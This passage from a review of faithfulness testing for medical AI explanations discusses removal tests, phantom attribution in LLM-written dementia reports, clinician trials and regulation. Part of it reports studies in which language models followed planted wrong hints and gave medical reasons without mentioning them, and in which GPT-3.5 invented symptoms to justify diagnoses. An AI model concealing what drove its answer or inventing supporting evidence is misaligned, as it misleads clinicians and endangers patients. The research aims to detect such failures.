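Counterfactual edits scored 0.00 everywhere and simulatability at most 0.08. These scores overstate the tests' weakness, because both tests gave each explanation only a pass or fail and the researchers counted a tie as a failure. Ties arise easily. For example, with a cut-off of 0.5, removing either the surgeon's call or the three findings changes classifier A's predicted label, so both explanations pass the removal test. The underlying scores, 0.53 for the call and 0.48 for the findings, at least rank the call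 first. Zaman and Srivastava found the same pattern when they replaced pass-or-fail results with changes in probability. In one comparison, a test's success rate rose from 0.01 to 0.82.

Their results also depend on whether the alterations worked. In the task based on analogies, the altered models scored the supposedly faithful explanation as more natural than the unfaithful one less than half the time, so some of the answers treated as correct may have been wrong. Still, a developer shouldn't rely on a single test, and should try each test on a pair like A and B before using it on a real system.

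### An order for the tests

It makes sense to start with the test that takes the least work and end with those that require a new classifier or many observers. The table shows how the sentence on the child's screen would do on each test, assuming the component that writes it sees only the three findings and the answer, and observers read the sentence as a strict rule.

| Order | Test | Classifier A | Classifier B | What a failure shows |
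|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Label swap | Fails | Fails | The component argues for whatever answer it receives |
| 2 | Counterfactual edit of the surgeon's call | Fails | Passes | The explanation omits an input that changes the prediction |
| 3 | Sufficiency | Fails | Passes | The cited findings don't produce the prediction without something else |
| 4 | Removal | Passes | Passes | The prediction hardly depends on the cited findings, or other inputs carry the same information |
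| 5 | Planted shortcut | Fails | Fails | The component can't detect a known influence, or leaves it out |
| 6 | Simulatability | Fails | Fails | The explanation is too vague to predict the classifier, or misleads the observer |

The label swap and the planted shortcut test the component, while the edit, sufficiency and removal tests examine a particular explanation, so the sentence can pass all three for classifier B even though its component uses no information about how B works. If the component fails the label swap, the developer can stop testing and present its text as a justification. If it passes, the developer should first edit the inputs most likely to be shortcuts, such as those that record what staff did.

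An explanation can fail a removal test even if it is faithful. If the record contains both the white cell count and the neutrophil count, the classifier may reach the same diagnosis when only one is removed, because the other carries similar information. The developer should therefore repeat the test with the related values removed together.

The results apply only to the version of the classifier that the developer tested. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) added a penalty to the training of a model that classifies court judgments, to try to make it fairer. The model's accuracy didn't change, but its attributions did worse on the sufficiency test in all five training runs. A hospital that retrains its classifier therefore has to repeat the faithfulness tests, even if the new version is as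 accurate as the old one.

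## What faithfulness tests have found in medical systems

Few faithfulness tests of medical systems have been published so far. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) reviews ways of scoring how well language models reason about patients. Of the six aspects of reasoning it considers, faithfulness has the weakest coverage, and the review found only one clinical study that removed parts of the evidence to see whether the answer changed. That study, like most of the available work, tests language models that explain their own answers. A study of dementia is much closer to the design in which one component predicts and another explains.

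### A language model that describes another model's attributions

In *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, Kamalov (2026) trained a neural network to predict which people with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's dementia within 36 months. An attribution method calculated how much each type of data contributed to the prediction. A language model turned these numbers into a report of up to 200 words for a doctor at a memory clinic.

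Clinics often lack some of the data that such a network uses. Scans for amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, are expensive, and many patients decline a lumbar puncture. Kamalov took 307 research volunteers with complete records and hid every combination of four types of data: MRI scans, amyloid scans, spinal fluid tests and a genetic test. After running the network on the remaining data, Kamalov could restore the hidden values and see how the prediction changed.

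#### Credit for a test that nobody did

When data are missing, many systems fill the gap with a substitute value. Suppose nobody has tested the child's blood yet, and the hospital's software enters 0.6 for raised white cells, the average in its records. Classifier A's sum is then −3.0 + 2.5 + 0.6 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.4, and the probability is 0.80. Compared with a child who has none of the four inputs, the white cells get an attribution of 0.6 even though nobody has measured them. Kamalov calls this phantom attribution and calculates its share of the total, ignoring signs:

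phantom share = attributions of missing data / attributions of all data

The child's phantom share is 0.6 / 4.4, or 14%. If the software compares the child with the average child instead, the attribution for white cells is 1.0 × (0.6 − 0.6) = 0, so the phantom share is also zero. In the dementia study, the phantom share was also zero when Kamalov filled gaps with averages and used average inputs for the comparison. Comparing with a sample of real participants raised it to 18%.

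Kamalov tried five ways of handling missing data, including one that left the missing type out of the calculation. With real participants as the comparison, the phantom share ranged from 12% to 23% on average, and from 28% to 45% when all four types were missing. Adding an input that marks data as missing gave the lowest shares. Some of the credit given to missing data may be legitimate, because the absence of a scan can shift a network's prediction, but the measure can't distinguish this effect from credit for invented values.

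#### Checking a report claim by claim

A separate language model split each report into claims and sorted them by type, and a program then checked them. The table shows the method applied to four invented claims about the child, whose blood test is still missing.

| Claim | Type | What the program checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The white cell count supports appendicitis" | Evidence | Whether the data were available | Wrong |
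| "The call to the surgeon raised the risk" | Direction | The sign of the attribution (+2.5) | Correct |
| "Tenderness mattered more than the call" | Ranking | The sizes of the attributions (0.8 and 2.5) | Wrong |
| "A white cell count would not change the assessment" | Further test | The probability after restoring the real value | Depends on the count |

Kamalov counted a difference of at least 0.10 in the probability as a change in the assessment. If the child's white cells are raised, the probability goes from 0.80 to 0.86, and the last claim is correct. If they are normal, the probability falls to 0.69, and the claim is wrong. The program also compared statements about confidence with how much five copies of the network disagreed.

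Four language models wrote 51,200 reports about 40 of the participants. Three were small versions of Qwen2.5, which anyone can download, and the fourth was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. They worked under four sets of instructions. The simplest included the attributions and a list of the available data, but did not mention that anything was missing. Others named the missing data or required a template with a field for it. Under the strictest, the program sent back wrong claims in the completed template with reasons, and the language model had up to three rounds to correct them.

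| Measure | Model | Attributions only | Missing data named | Template | Template and corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing data acknowledged | Qwen2.5 | 48% | 88% | 85% | 84% |
| | Sonnet 5.5 | 90% | 88% | 95% | 95% |
| Claims citing missing data as if observed | Qwen2.5 | 2.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| | Sonnet 5.5 | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Direction claims that match the attributions | Qwen2.5 | 87% | 88% | 86% | 88% |
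| | Sonnet 5.5 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Correct claims about further tests | Qwen2.5 | 39% | 27% | 41% | 69% |
| | Sonnet 5.5 | 17% | 6% | 82% | 99.9% |

Naming the missing data made a large difference to the Qwen models, but it also led them to sometimes report a gap in a complete record. This happened most often when the instructions told them to name what was missing. Kamalov found no such errors with the template, which let them enter "none".

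#### Errors that the checking program missed

Corrections did not make the Qwen models' direction claims more accurate, because the program rarely found those claims. Reports often gave the direction in a heading or a list, such as "Factors that increase the risk", and the extraction step missed it. In a sample of reports, the program found 120 claims about direction or ranking, while a stronger language model found 8,615 about direction alone. A physician reviewed another 50 reports and found a wrong direction or a false fact about the patient in 27 of them, none of which the program had flagged.

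Kamalov therefore used the stronger language models to measure the direction claims in the table. This was sensible, although there is little evidence that the models are accurate. One of the models had drafted the notes on the 50 reports, and the physician approved every note unchanged, so the notes are not an independent standard.

An error rate of 12% to 14% per claim also means that many reports contain at least one error. With the simplest instructions, the Qwen models made about nine direction claims per report, and at least one was wrong in 57% of the reports. Corrections reduced that share to 42%, mainly because the corrected reports were shorter.

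Sonnet's score of almost 100% measures only how well it described the attributions, and the phantom shares are a reason to doubt the attributions themselves. Kamalov also reports that the odds of citing missing data as evidence double as the phantom share rises from 0% to 100%, and concludes that developers need to reduce phantom attribution before they can expect faithful reports. But a rise from 12% to 23%, the gap between the best and worst methods, would multiply the odds by only about 1.08, while each additional missing type of data multiplied them by 2.4.

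#### Which test to order next

To check claims about further tests, Kamalov reran the network instead of consulting the attributions. In 71% of such statements, the Qwen models claimed that another test would change the assessment, but restoring the data changed it in only 26%. Sonnet claimed in 76% of its statements that the test would make no difference, and it missed between 5% and 26% of the real changes, depending on the test. Neither Sonnet nor the Qwen models had any basis for these claims, because attributions for the available data don't show how the network would respond to a new result.

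The 99.9% after corrections is less useful than it looks because the program corrected Sonnet using the hidden test result, which a clinic would not have. Kamalov recommends leaving such claims out or producing them by running the network on hypothetical values. For the child, the report could give a probability of 0.86 if the white cell count is raised and 0.69 if it is normal, which a doctor could use before ordering the test.

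The study covers only 40 people, and only 12 of them developed dementia. But Kamalov repeated part of it on 60 participants whose data were really missing, and the language models' output mentioned the gaps about as often as before.

### Language models that explain their own exam answers

In the remaining studies, one language model answers a question and explains its answer, with no separate classifier and no table of attributions to copy from. These studies all use MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam.

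*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) is the removal study that Jiang and colleagues found. The researchers gave 100 questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5. Each model listed up to five reasoning steps and quoted the phrase in the question that supported each step. The researchers then blanked out these phrases one at a time and asked the question again. Only 10% to 12% of the removals changed the answer.

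Removing a single step can't show whether the step was unnecessary or the remaining text repeats it, a general point that Jiang and colleagues also make. In the published example, the researchers blanked out "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still said that the baby had been in hospital several times with bacterial infections. The test therefore doesn't show that about 90% of the steps were unfaithful.

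A completely faithful explanation can fail this test even without repetition. Classifier B, for example, uses only the child's three clinical findings. Its probability falls from 0.86 to 0.69 without the white cells, to 0.73 without the tenderness and to 0.79 without the moving pain. None of these removals changes the predicted label, so an explanation that named exactly the right inputs would score 0 out of 3.

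#### Hints that the explanations leave out

Afolabi and colleagues also added a line to each question stating that a particular option was correct. When the line named a wrong option, the models chose it for 74 to 85 of the 100 questions. ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 91% to 26%, Claude's from 89% to 20% and Gemini's from 87% to 13%.

An automatic search for phrases such as "according to the hint" found none in ChatGPT's or Gemini's explanations. Claude mentioned the hint for 51 of the 100 questions, but followed it equally often whether or not it mentioned it. These omissions are the study's clearest evidence of unfaithful explanations, because the hint changed most of the answers. The search could have missed subtle references, though the researchers found no missed references in a sample they read.

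In another test, the researchers showed each model three example questions whose correct answer was always B. The models rarely chose B wrongly afterwards, so the researchers concluded that position had little influence. But the examples may have led Gemini to avoid B, since it was right 80% of the time when the correct answer was B and 97% of the time when it was another option. None of Gemini's explanations mentioned position.

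#### Do accuracy, consistency and agreement mislead?

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) reports a similar removal test, which Jiang and colleagues' review does not include. Six language models answered 150 questions and named the clinical concepts behind each answer. The researchers then removed these concepts from the questions one at a time, and 23.3% of the removals changed the answer.

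They argue that three apparent signs of a trustworthy model can mislead:

- **Accuracy:** removals changed the answer 21% of the time when the original answer was correct and 40% of the time when it was wrong.
- **Consistency:** the more often a model repeated an answer, the less often removals changed it (a correlation of −0.47).
- **Consensus:** pairs of models gave the same answer to 81% of questions, but their lists of concepts overlapped by only 9%.

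Language models can give different answers to the same question. Bolla and colleagues measured this variation by asking each question ten times, but did not subtract it from the removal results. The table shows the two side by side.

| Model | Repeat runs that differed from the usual answer | Removals that changed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 17% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8% | 33% |
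| MiniMax | 9% | 13% |
| MedGemma | 4% | 23% |
| OpenBioLLM | 27% | 28% |

If the removal runs used the same settings, ordinary variation could account for nearly all of OpenBioLLM's changes but only a small part of MedGemma's. It could also produce much of the pattern for accuracy and consistency, because an uncertain answer is more likely to be wrong, to vary when the question is repeated and to change after any removal, relevant or not. Researchers could correct for this by repeating the original question as often as the edited one and counting only the additional changes.

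Another possible reason is that easy questions contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so losing one makes no difference. Consistent with this, removals changed more answers on harder questions. Bolla and colleagues suspect that models use shortcuts on easy questions, but their test can't distinguish shortcuts from redundant clues.

The finding about consensus has a different weakness. An overlap of 9% between two models' lists of concepts is not evidence that they reason differently, because a single model's lists overlapped by only 3% to 14% when it answered the same question repeatedly. Some of the mismatch may come from wording, for instance if one list has "cardiac anomalies" and another has "overriding great vessel".

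Bolla and colleagues are right that a correct, consistent answer doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation. But their results don't establish the stronger claim that correct or consistent answers tend to have less faithful explanations.

#### The same pattern with opposite interpretations

Afolabi and colleagues also found that removing a phrase turned a wrong answer into the correct one 14% to 31% of the time, but turned a correct answer into a wrong one only 5% to 11% of the time. They took the corrections as evidence that the stated steps were often not the real reasons. Bolla and colleagues, however, counted the same kind of change as evidence that the explanations of wrong answers were more faithful.

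Both interpretations go further than the data allow, since uncertain answers would also produce this pattern. The figures for wrong answers in Afolabi and colleagues' study also come from only 8 to 14 questions per model. Overall, the removals lowered accuracy by 2 points for ChatGPT and 5 for Gemini. For Claude, the paper gives a fall of 1 point in the text and 8 in a table.

The gap between 10% and 23% is hard to interpret because the studies used different models, questions and removal methods. One removed a single quoted phrase, while the other tried to remove every explicit mention of a concept. A figure could be lower because the explanations were less faithful, because the model's answers changed less easily when the text was edited, or because the remaining text still contained some of the evidence.

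#### Tests of related abilities

*Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) used the same six models and the same number of questions as *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, so it is not independent support for that paper. It reports no faithfulness score. One part asked the models to make a small, realistic change to a case so that a different answer would become correct. Only 228 of 900 attempts succeeded. MedGemma succeeded 63% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 only 10%, although DeepSeek-R1 answered 82% of the original questions correctly.

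The other part added a description of the patient's race and sex to each question. The answer changed in 20.3% of 5,400 comparisons, but some of these changes would probably have happened without the description. The added text could also contradict the case, as in one question that described the patient first as a 45-year-old white man and then as a 25-year-old woman. These results are a reason to test a medical model's stability, but they can't show whether its explanations are faithful.

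### What the exam results mean for a separate explanation component

Sonnet's 99.9% for direction claims and the 10% to 23% from the removal tests measure different things. Sonnet had a table with the correct directions and only had to describe it. The models in the exam studies had no record of what had influenced their answers, and the researchers judged the explanations by editing the question. A hospital can't use the low figures to predict how often a language model will misdescribe a classifier's attributions.

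The hint test is more relevant because an explanation component that sees only the case and the classifier's answer is in much the same position as a language model told which option is correct. When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT and Gemini usually accepted it and gave medical reasons for the wrong option without mentioning the hint. A component built on such a model would probably justify many of the classifier's mistakes too, especially if it is instructed to explain the answer rather than question it. A label swap would test this directly.

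A separate classifier also makes some of the exam studies' problems easier to avoid. Classifier A gives the same probability every time it receives the same record, so a change after an edit can't be random variation. The developer can also measure changes in the probability even when the predicted label stays the same. Overlapping evidence, such as the white cell and neutrophil counts, remains a problem.

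### Whether newer models do better

Only Kamalov compares a newer language model, Sonnet 5.5, with older ones, the Qwen2.5 models, under the same conditions. Sonnet 5.5 described directions far more accurately and usually acknowledged missing data without being told about it. But when it wrote without the template, its claims about further tests were correct less often than the Qwen models' claims.

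The models' age may not be the reason for the improvement. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the share of correct direction claims in the template rose from 74% for the smallest model to 92% for the largest, so size matters. But with the simplest instructions, the largest model cited missing data as evidence in 4.4% of its claims, compared with 0.6% for the smallest, because it wrote more specific reports.

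We can't infer a trend from these studies for models that explain their own answers. Mayne and colleagues noted that planted hints influence the newest language models less and less, yet the three models in Afolabi and colleagues' study followed most of the wrong hints. The wording may explain the difference, since Afolabi and colleagues presented the hint as a fact about the correct answer. Repeating their test with newer models and several kinds of hint would help settle this.

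### The missing test for appendicitis

None of these five works reports a faithfulness test on appendicitis cases, though other researchers may have done one. The most similar published case, in Purkayastha and colleagues' study, is a 24-year-old man with tenderness in the lower right abdomen, no rebound tenderness, and a white cell count of 14.8 × 10^9/L, almost the same as the child's. But he has had loose stools for six weeks, and his scan points to Crohn's disease, a long-term inflammation of the bowel, which is the expected answer. When GPT-4o-mini had to change the case so that a different answer would fit, it changed the patient's sex to female, and its answer stayed the same.

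A developer could adapt Kamalov's method to a system like ClaMPAPP by taking the records of children with complete blood and ultrasound results, hiding some of the results and checking whether the report still cites them. XGBoost sends missing values down a default branch at each split, so a missing ultrasound measurement could raise or lower the predicted risk. The developer would need to calculate attributions to measure this effect and check whether the report presents it as a finding in the child.

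## Testing whether explanations help clinicians catch errors

Even if ClaMPAPP's reports describe its classifier accurately, they may not help doctors make better diagnoses. In Düsseldorf, the system was wrong about 58 of the 301 children. A useful explanation would help doctors recognise those 58 mistakes without making them reject the 243 correct predictions. Testing this requires an experiment with doctors, and many published experiments measure something else.

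### Why agreement can rise while accuracy falls

Researchers often ask doctors whether they agree with a prediction, trust the system or like the explanation. A persuasive explanation can raise all of these ratings by making wrong predictions more convincing, and a study that shows doctors only correct predictions can't detect this. In *Explaining graph convolutional network predictions for clinicians*, a study of Alzheimer's disease, experts judged five predictions, all of them correct. They accepted both the prediction and its reasons in 71% of their responses, but we can't tell from this whether they would have noticed a mistake. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also used only correct advice, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation.

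A better experiment reports two rates, each measured with and without the explanation:

acceptance rate = correct predictions that doctors accept / all correct predictions

rejection rate = wrong predictions that doctors reject / all wrong predictions

The numbers in this table are invented. Doctors judge 100 children with suspected appendicitis, and the classifier is right about 80 of them.

| | Prediction alone | Prediction with explanation |
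|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions accepted (of 80) | 68 | 70 |
| Wrong predictions accepted (of 20) | 8 | 15 |
| Agreement with the classifier | 76% | 85% |
| Accuracy of the doctors' diagnoses | 80% | 75% |

The diagnosis is either appendicitis or no appendicitis, so a doctor who rejects a wrong prediction makes the right diagnosis. With the explanation, the acceptance rate for correct predictions rises from 85% to 87.5%, but the rejection rate for wrong predictions falls from 60% to 25%. An experiment with only the 80 correct predictions would have shown only the small improvement.

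The effect on accuracy also depends on e, the share of predictions that are wrong:

change in accuracy = (1 − e) × change in acceptance rate + e × change in rejection rate

Here, that is 0.8 × 2.5 − 0.2 × 35, a loss of 5 percentage points. If the classifier were wrong about only 5% of children, the same two changes would raise overall accuracy by 0.6 points, even though doctors had become much worse at catching errors. Researchers should therefore always report the two rates separately.

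### Three doctors and a language model's explanations

In *Deciphering Diagnoses*, Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov (2023) measured how explanations affect agreement. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, a patient's complaints and a diagnosis, and asked it to explain why the two matched. The model had no information about how the diagnosis was reached, so this was a case-and-answer design.

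Three experienced doctors first judged 500 diagnoses from Russian health records, each shown with an explanation. They decided whether each diagnosis was a valid hypothesis given the patient's complaints. They then judged 500 diagnoses without explanations, including 473 from the first set.

| | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 | Doctor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted with the explanation | 426 | 397 | 455 |
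| Accepted without it | 399 | 378 | 414 |
| Accepted only with it | 38 | 39 | 48 |
| Accepted only without it | 11 | 17 | 7 |

All three doctors agreed with the diagnoses significantly more often when they saw an explanation. When they judged 131 diagnoses twice, they changed their minds about 2% to 7% of them, but inconsistency alone should produce about as many changes in one direction as in the other. A more serious problem is that every doctor saw the explanations first, so the results would look the same if the doctors had become stricter as the study went on.

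#### What happened when the diagnosis was wrong

The study can't show whether explanations help clinicians catch errors. The comparison with and without explanations used only diagnoses recorded by the patients' own doctors, which Umerenkov and colleagues treated as correct. In a further stage, a separate classifier predicted a diagnosis from each patient's complaints, and GPT-3.5 Turbo explained it. The doctors saw the classifier's diagnoses only with explanations, so nobody knows how many they would have accepted without them.

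Only 131 of the classifier's 500 diagnoses matched the recorded ones. Each doctor must have accepted at least 83% of the other 369, even if every diagnosis that doctor rejected was among them. Those 369 weren't necessarily wrong, because several diseases can fit the same complaints, and the patient's own doctor may have had information that the complaints didn't include. All three doctors accepted more of the classifier's diagnoses than of the recorded ones, although the difference was not significant for one of them.

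The explanations are better evidence of the risk. One patient had mostly normal blood pressure readings and bruises from the cuff, and the diagnosis was hypertensive heart disease. GPT-3.5 Turbo's explanation was that high blood pressure can damage the vessels and lead to bruising. One doctor objected that even high blood pressure doesn't cause such bruises, and suggested a shortage of platelets or another bleeding problem. According to Umerenkov and colleagues, most of the errors they analysed arose because the language model tried to connect every symptom to the diagnosis.

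The doctors did not catch all of these errors. A researcher with medical training re-examined 40 explanations that at least two doctors had marked as faulty and found invented symptoms in 24 of them, but the doctors' comments mentioned invented symptoms in only 12. The doctors had focused on whether the symptoms fitted the disease and often did not check whether the patient had reported them.

### A trial with deliberately biased models

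Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested wrong predictions directly in a randomised trial published in *JAMA*. In the trial, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

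Each participant saw two patients without AI and then six with a model's predictions. For three of the six, the predictions came from a reasonably accurate model, and for the other three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, gives the example of a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the participants also received a heatmap showing which areas of the X-ray had influenced the prediction.

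Without AI, the participants' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how much it changed, in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

For the biased models, Jabbour and colleagues estimated that the heatmaps improved accuracy by 2.3 points, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The heatmaps may have improved accuracy a little or slightly reduced it. Even a 7.2-point improvement would have recovered less than two thirds of the accuracy lost.

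An explanation can point to a shortcut without helping doctors reject the prediction. The heatmaps contained a clue to the bias because, as Malcom and Smith report, they highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which is common in patients over 80. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a patient who did not have pneumonia and whose heatmap marked areas outside the lungs, yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia.

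One possible reason is that a heatmap shows where the model responded but not what it detected there. A clinician had to work out that a coloured patch over bone meant "this patient is old". The sentence "The probability is high mainly because the patient is over 80" would have been much easier to interpret, but the trial didn't test explanations in words. It also didn't test a language model that generates a justification for the biased prediction from the patient's symptoms. Such a justification might do more harm than a heatmap, because it wouldn't contain even an obscure clue to the bias.

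### What other experiments add

The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* rated only eight of the studies it covered, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans three times. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a map of the areas that influenced the prediction. The increase after adding the map was not significant, and part of it could have come from looking at the same scans again.

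A comparison with unaided doctors would have shown a 6.0-point gain from the system, but 5.2 of those points came from the prediction alone. The overall accuracy figures also don't show whether the map helped doctors catch the AI's mistakes.

Two other studies in that group measured opinions. One randomly assigned 118 people to different kinds of explanation and found that counterfactual ones, which show how the input would have to change for a different result, did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants were not medical experts. The other surveyed 97 clinicians, who rated heatmaps highly for clarity and trust, but a survey can't show whether the heatmaps would have improved their diagnoses.

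### Doctors who want a justification

Some doctors may want evidence for a diagnosis rather than an account of how the classifier reached it. For *CheXplain* (2020), researchers surveyed 39 referring physicians, who send patients for X-rays, and 38 radiologists, who interpret the images. They then designed a prototype with three physicians and tested it with six others. Radiologists tended to want details of how an AI had processed an image. Referring physicians often looked for outside evidence that the result was right, such as the patient's earlier X-rays and history or how common the disease is. *CheXplain* calls this justification and recommends giving referring physicians more of it.

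This kind of evidence could help a doctor catch an error, because an earlier X-ray can contradict a prediction as well as support it. That matters because the referring physicians in the survey expected to need explanations mainly when they thought the AI was wrong or weren't sure whether they or the AI was right.

Two of the six physicians who tried the prototype wrongly thought the AI had analysed the patient's earlier X-rays, which the prototype displayed only for comparison. They mistook information meant to justify the diagnosis for an account of how the model reached it. The survey asked about a hypothetical AI and the groups were small, so *CheXplain* is better evidence of what doctors ask for than of what improves their diagnoses.

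### Designing a trial for appendicitis

A hospital could test an explanation component by randomly assigning doctors to four groups and showing every group the same children's findings.

| Group | Additional information on the screen |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | The probability |
| 3 | The probability and a justification, labelled as one |
| 4 | The probability and the inputs that influenced it most |

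Comparing group 2 with group 1 shows whether the prediction alone helps or harms, and comparing groups 3 and 4 with group 2 shows what each kind of explanation adds. Using separate groups also avoids the order effects that make the results from the three Russian-speaking doctors and the neurosurgeons hard to interpret.

#### Which wrong predictions to include

The trial needs wrong predictions with different causes. For example, at the hospital where staff call a surgeon for every child with abdominal pain, classifier A gives a child with tenderness but neither of the other two findings a 0.57 probability of appendicitis. Suppose this child doesn't have appendicitis. Group 3 might read that tenderness in the lower right abdomen supports the diagnosis. Group 4 would read that the call to the surgeon had the largest influence, and a doctor who knows the hospital's policy could discount the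 prediction.

Another child might have all three findings because of a different illness. If staff have called a surgeon, classifier A gives 0.86, and groups 3 and 4 both see good medical reasons for a wrong diagnosis. An explanation that helps clinicians catch the error with the first child may not help them catch this one, so a trial with only one of these errors would give a misleading result.

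The wrong predictions should also come with the most convincing explanations the component produces for them. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a different test, in which researchers created faulty explanations by randomly pairing patients' features with contributions to the recommended insulin dose. Experts then made sure that none of them happened to describe a plausible, rare case. Clinicians chose a dose without AI, then with the AI's recommended dose, and finally with that dose and an explanation they didn't know was faulty.

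That test can show whether clinicians follow an explanation that makes no medical sense. A language model is more likely to give sensible reasons for a wrong answer, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did for the bruises. To find such cases, the hospital could run the component on the classifier's past mistakes and ask doctors who don't know the correct diagnosis to rate how convincing each explanation is. The trial should include the explanations they rate most convincing.

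#### How many wrong predictions

A small trial can easily miss a real change in the rejection rate. For two groups with rejection rates p and q, a standard approximation for the number of judgements needed in each group is:

n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

Using 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 60% to 70% takes about 353 judgements of wrong predictions in each group. If only 20% of the trial's predictions were wrong, each group would have to make about 1,765 judgements in total. The number needed is higher still, because judgements by the same doctor tend to resemble each other.

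The hospital can save effort by including a larger share of wrong predictions in the test than doctors would see in practice. It can then use the classifier's real error rate, e, in the earlier formula to estimate the effect on accuracy. But doctors who see many mistakes may become more suspicious than they would be at work, so the estimate could be too optimistic.

#### What to measure

The main outcome should be the doctor's final diagnosis, compared with a laboratory examination of the removed appendix or, for children who had no operation, with what happened to them afterwards. The researchers should report missed cases and false alarms separately, because a burst appendix and an unnecessary operation are different harms. They should also record how long each decision takes. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of image classifiers in which participants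 needed 140% more time for a complicated visual explanation than for an ordinary heatmap.

If group 3 caught more errors than group 2, the hospital would have good reason to keep the justifications, but not to treat them as descriptions of the classifier. The hospital should keep counting accepted errors after it introduces the system, because doctors behave differently when reading about a child than when treating one in a busy emergency department.

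### What developers have to document

Lago and colleagues work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. They propose a standard scorecard for explanations with four criteria:

| Criterion | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether the explanation stays similar when the input changes slightly |
| Plausibility | Whether it matches what human experts would point to |
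| Fidelity | Whether it matches how the model reached its output |
| Usefulness | Whether it helps the user do the task |

Fidelity here means faithfulness, and consistency is unrelated to the expert model. The scorecard also has space for the intended users, the explanation method's limitations and known failures.

Lago and colleagues insist on testing plausibility and fidelity separately. Their example is a classifier that uses patient information in the background of an image to separate sick people from healthy ones. An explanation that highlights the background would have low plausibility and high fidelity.

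However, they recommend testing the criteria in the order of the table and involving clinicians only once an explanation has passed the first three. This saves money, but it would exclude the explanation "mainly because someone called a surgeon", which is faithful to classifier A but implausible. Nobody would then find out whether that explanation helps clinicians catch errors. A developer should therefore let an implausible but faithful explanation go on to the trial, and investigate the classifier at the same time. The framework sets no pass marks, and its demonstration, on 150 synthetic mammograms, did not test usefulness.

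#### The FDA's guidance

US law exempts decision support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria. The fourth requires the software to be intended to let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations.

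To meet this criterion, the FDA recommends that developers identify the inputs, describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm, and point out missing or unexpected data for the individual patient. It adds that some developers may need to test their software with users. Software for urgent decisions can't meet the criterion, because a professional is unlikely to have enough time for a review. The FDA is also concerned that people rely more on automated advice under time pressure.

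One of the FDA's examples comes close to requiring faithfulness. In it, a program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram but doesn't adequately disclose which information it uses, how representative its training data are, or the "key variables that influenced the recommendations". The FDA concludes that a professional can't review the basis for the suggestions. By the same reasoning, a screen for classifier A that leaves out the surgeon's call would probably fail too.

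But the guidance doesn't define faithfulness or require a test of it. Its recommendations are not binding, and software that fails the fourth criterion is still allowed. That software remains a medical device, subject to rules the guidance doesn't cover. Many appendicitis systems would be devices regardless of their explanations, because software that analyses ultrasound images fails another criterion, and a probability that helps a surgeon decide whether to operate today may well count as support for an urgent decision.

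#### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on systems it classes as high-risk, which can include diagnostic software. Article 13 requires such a system to be transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

Neither article requires a test of faithfulness, and the Act doesn't specify how faithful an explanation must be. A regulator could still object under Article 13 to an explanation that hides the surgeon's call, because it makes the 0.86 harder to interpret. These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment that took effect in July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type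 of system.

#### A record for classifier A

A developer who wants doctors and inspectors to be able to judge an explanation component should document more than either set of rules clearly requires. For classifier A, the record could look like this:

| Subject | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Inputs | All four, including who calls the surgeon and when |
| Explanation component | Whether it receives attributions or only the findings and the probability |
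| Label on the screen | Whether the text is a justification or an account of the classifier |
| Faithfulness | The tests, the edits to patients' records, the results and the classifier's version |
| Effect on doctors | Acceptance and rejection rates, with and without the explanation |
| Known failures | Hospitals that call a surgeon for every child with abdominal pain |

If nobody has run a trial with wrong predictions, the entry for the effect on doctors should read "not tested", even if satisfaction ratings are high.
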